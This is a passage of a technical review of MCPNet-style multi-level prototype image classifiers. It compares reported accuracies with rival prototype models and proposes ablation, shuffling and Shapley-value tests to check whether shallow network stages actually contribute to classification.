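| Study | Prototypes examined | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 2,000 in the last layer of a ProtoPNet | Five edits, measured for every prototype |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Last layer of ProtoPNets with three different networks | Noise and compression |
| Pach and colleagues | End of the greyscale branch, plus a separate colour branch | False colours, measured by accuracy only |
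| Baniecki and Biecek | Final features of ProtoViT and PIP-Net | Replaced prototypes and hidden markers |
| MCPNet++ project page | Several depths | Two edited pictures, without a summary measurement |

Like a shallow layer, LucidPPN's colour branch processes only simple information, but Pach and colleagues designed it to use only colour, so it doesn't show what stage 1 of an ordinary network learns. The names given to MCPNet's shallow prototypes, such as "white" and "brown", therefore still haven't been tested systematically by editing images.

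Such a test would take only 6,000 passes through MCPNet's ResNet-50 for 1,000 pictures and five edited versions of each. Each pass produces the responses of all 120 prototypes, covering every stage. If shallow prototypes mostly encode colour and deep ones mostly encode objects, the average drop in response caused by greyscale should shrink from stage 1 to stage 4. A drop from shuffling that grows with depth would be weaker support, because wider receptive fields alone could produce it.

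## Testing whether every stage contributes to the decision

An edit test can show that a stage 1 prototype responds to brown, but the classifier might give the same answers without that prototype. MCPNet uses every prototype to calculate the distance between a picture and a class, but a prototype's effect may be too small to change an answer, or it may duplicate what another stage supplies. Testing this requires comparing the classifier with and without a given stage. The accuracy figures in *MCPNet* do not include that comparison.

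### What the accuracy figures compare

The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, in percent. The rival prototype models use only the last feature map. ST-ProtoPNet adds prototypes close to the boundaries between classes, and Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position. The networks in the first three columns started from ImageNet weights, and those in the fourth from weights trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The models in the last column trained on a tenth of the ImageNet training pictures.

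| Model | AWA2 | Caltech101 | CUB-200-2011 | CUB-200-2011, iNaturalist weights | ImageNet sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 94.92 | 94.21 | 77.94 | – | – |
| MCPNet | 93.92 | 93.88 | 80.15 | 86.28 | 61.73 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 93.76 | 95.95 | 76.34 | 87.63 | 58.15 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 85.51 | 93.88 | 73.42 | 85.66 | 1.48 |
| PIP-Net | 85.99 | 87.86 | 70.99 | 82.33 | 0.10 |
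| ProtoTree | 90.60 | 72.19 | 18.00 | 77.22 | 9.07 |

MCPNet is one percentage point less accurate than the plain network on AWA2, a difference of about 93 of the 9,330 test pictures. On the birds it is 2.21 points more accurate, a difference of 128 pictures. Wang and colleagues also tested ResNet-34, ResNet-152, Inception v3 and ConvNeXt-tiny, which makes 15 comparisons with a plain network in all. MCPNet was less accurate in 13 of them, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. The two exceptions were the gain above and ResNet-152, also on the birds.

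ST-ProtoPNet has no shallow prototypes but does about as well as MCPNet. It is 0.16 points behind on AWA2 and two points ahead on Caltech101. On the birds, MCPNet leads by 3.8 points with ImageNet weights and trails by 1.35 with iNaturalist weights. Switching from ImageNet to iNaturalist weights raises MCPNet's accuracy by 6 points and ST-ProtoPNet's by 11, so pretraining matters more here than the difference between the two designs.

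Some of the rivals' scores are too low to be good evidence about their designs. PIP-Net's accuracy on the ImageNet sample is 0.10 percent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes, so its training failed. ProtoTree's accuracy on birds rises from 18 to 77 percent with the other starting weights.

In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) compare MCPNet with their own model, which leaves a trained network unchanged and matches the vectors of its last feature map with a fixed set of prototypes. They report 87.6 percent accuracy on CUB-200-2011 for ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-tiny and 83.45 percent for MCPNet. They probably copied the second figure from the 2024 paper, which gives the same number to the last digit. Most of the four-point gap seems to come from the training set-up, because the plain ConvNeXt-tiny reaches 88.4 percent in their comparison and only 84.55 percent in *MCPNet*.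 ProtoQuant scores 0.8 points below the plain network in its own paper, and MCPNet scores 1.1 points below the one in its paper.

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net themselves but didn't include MCPNet, so neither comparison independently measures MCPNet's accuracy.

Even if MCPNet were reliably more accurate than a plain ResNet-50, that would not show that the shallow stages help. The two networks also differ in their losses and in how they assign a class, and either difference could raise or lower accuracy. Testing the effect of the stages would require comparing two MCPNets that differ only in which stages contribute to the distribution.

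### Five pictures per class

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the prototypes work for new classes. They divided the animals in AWA2 into seen and unseen classes, trained MCPNet on the seen classes and calculated the prototypes from them. For each unseen class, they averaged the MCP distributions of five randomly chosen pictures. MCPNet then assigned each remaining picture to the class with the nearest average.

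| Model | Accuracy with five pictures per class |
|---|---|
| MCPNet | 73.79% |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 60.55% |
| ProtoTree | 33.68% |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 30.15% |
| PIP-Net | 26.17% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 19.71% |

MCPNet's 13-point lead over the plain network is the strongest result in the paper, and it suggests that MCPNet's features transfer well to new animals. It's less clear how much the shallow stages contributed to the lead. According to the paper, the plain network used the same classification mechanism as MCPNet. If that included prototypes from all four stages, the lead must come from the training, because both models had shallow prototypes. If the plain network used only its last feature map, the lead combines the effects of training and of the extra stages.

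The comparison with the other prototype models is less fair. Those models were trained on the seen classes and then for a single epoch on the five pictures per new class. Wang and colleagues chose one epoch because MCPNet also processes those pictures only once. But MCPNet only has to compute an average for each new class, while the other models have to learn new weights. With ten new classes, for example, an epoch would contain 50 pictures, less than one batch of 64, so the weights would be updated only once. A fairer test would average the other models' prototype similarities for each new class and assign pictures to the nearest average, as MCPNet does.

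### The evidence for individual stages

The 2024 paper and its supplement do not report accuracy with a stage left out. For individual stages, they provide only selected pictures and a measure of how much each prototype varies between classes.

The clearest of the selected cases is a picture of a grizzly bear whose deep-stage responses also fit a buffalo. Wang and colleagues could have deleted the shallow-stage responses and classified the picture again. If the answer had changed to buffalo, this would have shown that the shallow stages decided the case.

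A low standard deviation across the class averages shows that a prototype doesn't separate the classes. A high value is harder to interpret, because the responses may vary just as much between pictures of the same class. If brown is stronger on average in bears than in wolves but varies widely within both, it will often point to the wrong animal. Dividing the variance between classes by the variance within them would give a better measure.

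A more direct calculation uses each prototype's contribution to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. When a picture's entry p and a class's entry q are close together, with m as their midpoint, this contribution is approximately:

contribution ≈ (p − q)² / (8m)

Adding up these terms within a stage gives the stage's contribution to the distance. The difference between a stage's contributions to two class distances shows how much it favours one class over the other. In the invented fox and wolf example, the colour prototype supplies about nine tenths of the fox's lead. Anyone with a trained MCPNet could make this comparison for every test picture, using the correct class and its closest competitor.

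Stage 1 is at a disadvantage because it has only 8 prototypes, while stage 4 has 64. If the program divides all the responses by one common sum, and a typical entry is equally large at both stages, each stage 1 entry must differ √8 (about 2.8) times as much as a stage 4 entry for the two stages to contribute equally. Normalising each stage separately removes this disadvantage.

Training can make up for the small number of entries, because the class loss also acts directly on stage 1 and may make its prototypes more class-specific. A prototype that first responded to brown in general might come to respond to the particular brown of a moose's coat, or to dry grass if one species often stands in it. To check this, a researcher could compare how well stage 1 separates the classes before and after training.

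### Removing a stage

The contributions show how much each stage adds to the distance, but not whether the classifier would still work without a given stage. Testing that requires removing the stage. The following test uses a trained MCPNet, and stage 1 stands for whichever stage is being tested.

1. Calculate all 120 responses for every test picture and record the accuracy.
2. Delete the stage 1 entries from the pictures and the class averages, rescale the remaining entries so that they add up to 1, and classify all the pictures again.
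3. Restore the entries. Then give each picture the eight stage 1 responses of another randomly chosen test picture, rescale, and classify again. Repeat this with different random choices.
4. As a control, exchange the stage 1 responses only between pictures of the same class. Accuracy should barely fall.
5. As a second control, delete eight randomly chosen entries from stage 4.
6. Retrain the network from the same starting weights without stage 1 in the distribution, and measure accuracy again.

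Deletion removes the information, so the loss of accuracy shows how much the classifier depended on it. Shuffling replaces it with wrong information, so a fox may receive the colours of a polar bear. If the classifier gives colour much weight, it will then make an error that it wouldn't make without colour. Accuracy will therefore usually fall further after shuffling than after deletion. Keeping the eight responses together when shuffling gives each picture a combination that occurs in a real photograph.

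The rescaling in step 2 can itself change the answer, as the fox and wolf calculation shows, so it makes sense to report the result with and without rescaling. The control in step 5 separates the effect of the stage from the effect of having fewer entries.

Step 6 removes only the stage 1 prototypes from the distribution and the class loss. The network has to keep the stage 1 layers because stage 2 needs their output. The CKA loss should stay at all four stages so that nothing else changes. An especially useful version would keep only the 64 prototypes of stage 4. Comparing this single-level MCPNet with the full model would directly test the paper's main claim.

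The results of deletion and retraining have to be read together.

| Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after retraining without the stage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Returns to the original level | The trained classifier uses the stage, but other stages can learn to supply the same information |
| Falls | Stays low | The stage supplies something that the others can't easily replace |
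| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The classifier doesn't need the stage |
| Hardly changes | Falls | The stage helps during training but is no longer necessary afterwards |

The last combination is plausible because a class loss at stage 1 may improve the features that stages 2 to 4 build on, even if the stage 1 entries have no effect on the final answers.

Janusz and colleagues provide a real example of the first combination, although with single prototypes instead of stages. With ConvNeXt-tiny on CUB-200-2011, ProtoQuant was 87.76 percent accurate with its full set of prototypes. Keeping only the ten most heavily weighted prototypes for each class reduced accuracy to 67.21 percent, but fine-tuning the reduced model raised it to 86.07 percent. The model could therefore do almost as well without the other prototypes, although the initial drop alone would have suggested that they were indispensable.

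Schlinge and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's pruning step, which is meant to remove prototypes that match the background instead of an object part. On CUB-200-2011 it removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and accuracy fell from 70.18 to 69.12 percent. They conclude that the removed prototypes still played a significant role. But the drop is smaller than the standard deviation over their four runs, which was 1.3 points before pruning and 1.8 after, so the averages alone are weak evidence for this. A drop in every run would be more convincing. On NICO, a collection of animal pictures with varied backgrounds, accuracy rose slightly after pruning.

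Steps 2 to 5 avoid this problem because they use the same trained network throughout. A researcher can count the pictures whose classification changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. If 60 become wrong and 13 become right, accuracy on AWA2 falls by only half a percentage point, but a split this uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. Step 6 needs several runs for each version because retraining introduces random variation.

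The test should also measure accuracy for each class. Suppose colour matters for only three of the 50 animals in AWA2, and removing stage 1 lowers accuracy on each of them by 15 points. If the classes are equally large, overall accuracy falls by just 0.9 points. The 15-point drop is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know why the classifier confuses foxes and wolves.

### Stages that duplicate each other

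Removing one stage at a time can miss a contribution when two stages carry the same information. This is likely for colour, which Baloian and colleagues could still usually identify from stage 4. The comparison by Schlinge and colleagues provides indirect support. They infer from how close together the prototypes lie that the features ProtoPNet takes from the last layer mainly encode generic shape and colour.

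Removing one stage at a time can make useful stages look unimportant. Suppose a classifier has two stages and 50 classes, so guessing gives 2 percent accuracy. Each stage alone gives 80 percent, and both together give 82 percent. Removing either stage lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, even though either one is nearly sufficient by itself.

The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, addresses this by averaging the gain in accuracy from adding a stage over every order in which the stages could be added. In the example, each stage gains 78 points when it comes first and 2 points when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 40. The two values add up to 80, the whole improvement over guessing. Four stages have only 15 combinations, and the program can reuse responses across them, so the calculation takes little compute, although each combination still needs the rescaling from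 step 2.

Deleting entries tests only a stage's direct contribution. The stage 1 feature map stays intact, so colour information in it can still affect the classification through the prototypes of stages 2 to 4. Testing the whole contribution requires changing the feature map itself, for example by replacing a segment's channels with their average values and rerunning the rest of the network. If deleting the stage 1 entries barely lowers accuracy but replacing the channels lowers it a lot, the classifier uses stage 1 information mainly through the later stages.

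### Balancing the stages in MCPNet++

The successor model changes the training in two ways that affect how the stages share the work. According to the project page for *MCPNet++*, a contrastive class-wise concept loss replaces the CCD loss. It makes the concept responses of pictures from the same class more similar and separates those of different classes. A common form of contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, is:

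L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between a picture and a second picture of the same class. The sum runs over the second picture and the pictures of other classes, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Suppose a picture of a fox has a similarity of 0.9 to another fox and 0.7 to a wolf. With only these two in the sum, the loss is 0.51 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.13 at a temperature of 0.1. At the lower temperature, a lead of 0.2 brings the loss close to zero. The project page does not state which form of the loss MCPNet++ uses.

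The CCD loss ignores another class once the correct class leads it by a set margin, whereas InfoNCE keeps pushing the correct class further ahead, though more weakly as the lead grows. If a contrastive loss compares the responses of all stages together, it doesn't depend on which stage separates the classes, so the network could satisfy it with stage 4 alone.

Layer-wise dropout randomly drops the concept responses of one layer at a time during training, so the classifier has to rely on the others. Wang, Wang and Chiu say this reduces over-reliance on the most discriminative layer. Their decision to add it suggests they considered uneven reliance a real risk in the original design, but they describe it as a precaution and don't report how uneven the reliance was.

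Dropout of this kind may do little to increase stage 1's contribution to the decision. When the program drops stage 4, stages 2 and 3 are still available, and stage 3 of an ordinary network already responds to many objects. After training, stages 3 and 4 could each compensate for the loss of the other while stage 1 remains unimportant. A researcher could detect this by deleting stages 3 and 4 together in the test above.

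Dropout also changes how to interpret the removal test. A network trained with missing stages will probably lose little accuracy when one is removed, because it has learned to compensate. A small loss is therefore weaker evidence that a stage is unused in MCPNet++ than in MCPNet. The Shapley value is more useful here than single deletions.

A more direct way to balance the layers is to give each one the same number of prototypes, as the vision transformer example in the *MCPNet++* code repository does.

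The project page describes the accuracy of MCPNet++ as competitive with ResNet-50 and DeiT-B-16, a vision transformer. Its text doesn't report accuracy with any stage left out or separate the effect of dropout from that of the new loss. The full article, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2026, may include these results.

Wang et al. took another approach to the same problem with medical images in *MVP-CBM*. Their model first estimates named concepts and then derives the diagnosis from them. It learns how strongly each concept is associated with features at different layers and combines a sparse selection of the responses. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on several public datasets. Such associations could show which layers a concept draws on, but a strong association doesn't prove that removing the layer would reduce accuracy.

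### Linking the stages in MCPNet-CLL

The loss with which Moon and Shin link neighbouring layers has three parts:

- It pulls each prototype towards the most closely related prototype in the next layer, using InfoNCE with a temperature that changes gradually during training.
- It pushes away prototypes that are very similar but unrelated in meaning.
- It keeps prototypes within a layer at least a certain distance apart, so that several of them don't settle on the same concept.

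They tested the model on synthetic shapes, AWA2, Caltech101 and CUB-200-2011. They report that it was at least as accurate as the baseline and scored higher on completeness, purity and distinctiveness. Researchers define these three measures in several ways, so a score is hard to interpret without its formula.

Completeness describes how much of a classifier's performance the concepts can account for. One common formula is:

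completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy of guessing)

This score is 1 by definition for MCPNet as a whole, because the model classifies using only its concepts, but it would be informative for a single stage. If stage 1 alone reached 40 percent on AWA2, its completeness would be (40 − 2) / (93.92 − 2), or 0.41. The removal test already produces the figures for this calculation.

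Purity describes how consistently a prototype matches one thing. Janusz and colleagues measure it by agreement with the body parts that people marked in bird pictures. On the test pictures, ProtoPNet scores 0.46, ProtoQuant 0.47 and PIP-Net 0.93. The 0.93 comes from the original PIP-Net, which uses a grid of 28 by 28 positions. With a 7 by 7 grid and most of the network frozen, PIP-Net scores only 0.34. Stages 2 and 4 of ResNet-50 have these same two grid sizes, so a difference in purity between them could come from the grid instead of from what the prototypes encode.

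The choice of pictures also affects purity. Schlinge and colleagues note that the original purity score for PIP-Net uses only the ten nearest training pictures. Consistency was much lower when they measured it over a whole test set.

Purity based on body parts also puts shallow prototypes at a disadvantage. A prototype for white may match a white belly in one picture and a white wing in the next, so it scores badly even if it responds only to white. A fair measure for stage 1 would use colour labels. AWA2 has no body-part labels, so a purity score there must use some other kind of label or comparison.

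Distinctiveness is how little the prototypes overlap, and one could calculate it as 1 minus the average similarity between their responses. In MCPNet's ResNet-50, the CKA loss already reduces the average overlap within stages 3 and 4 to less than 0.02, which leaves little room for improvement. If distinctiveness rises noticeably there, it must measure something that CKA does not, such as overlap between stages.

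### Does a link show how features combine?

Moon and Shin say that their visualisations show smooth changes from layer to layer, and that this confirms a more faithful account of the model's reasoning. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the loss trains the network to make neighbouring layers resemble each other. Smooth changes therefore show that the training worked, but they don't show that a later prototype depends on the earlier one.

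Suppose training has linked a stage 1 prototype for orange to a stage 2 prototype for fox fur, and both respond strongly to foxes. The stage 2 prototype might still get its signal from other stage 1 channels, such as those for fine texture. It would then respond just as strongly if the channels for orange were silent, and the link would describe only a correlation that the loss had created.

The meaning of the link also depends on what the loss compares. If it compares the lists of 32 numbers directly, the similarity is partly arbitrary, because the first channel of a stage 1 segment has no natural connection with the first channel of a stage 2 segment. Reordering the channels within a segment, along with their weights, changes this similarity without changing any response. If the loss compares responses across pictures, a link means at least that the two prototypes tend to respond strongly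 to the same pictures.

The links could also weaken the case for using several depths. A stage 2 prototype that closely follows one from stage 1 adds little new information. The loss terms that push prototypes apart should limit this redundancy, and the removal test would show whether they do. If MCPNet-CLL loses less accuracy than MCPNet when a stage is removed, its stages probably duplicate each other more.

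Post hoc methods such as VCC and CRP estimate dependence between layers from the trained network, so they could check the links in MCPNet-CLL. A more direct test would be to replace the channels of the stage 1 segment for orange with their average values and run the rest of the network. If the link reflects a real dependence, the response of the linked stage 2 prototype should fall further than the average for stage 2 prototypes with no link to orange. Repeating this for every link would show how many reflect a real dependence. Running the same test on an MCPNet trained without the linking loss would show whether the loss created these dependencies or only made existing ones easier to see.
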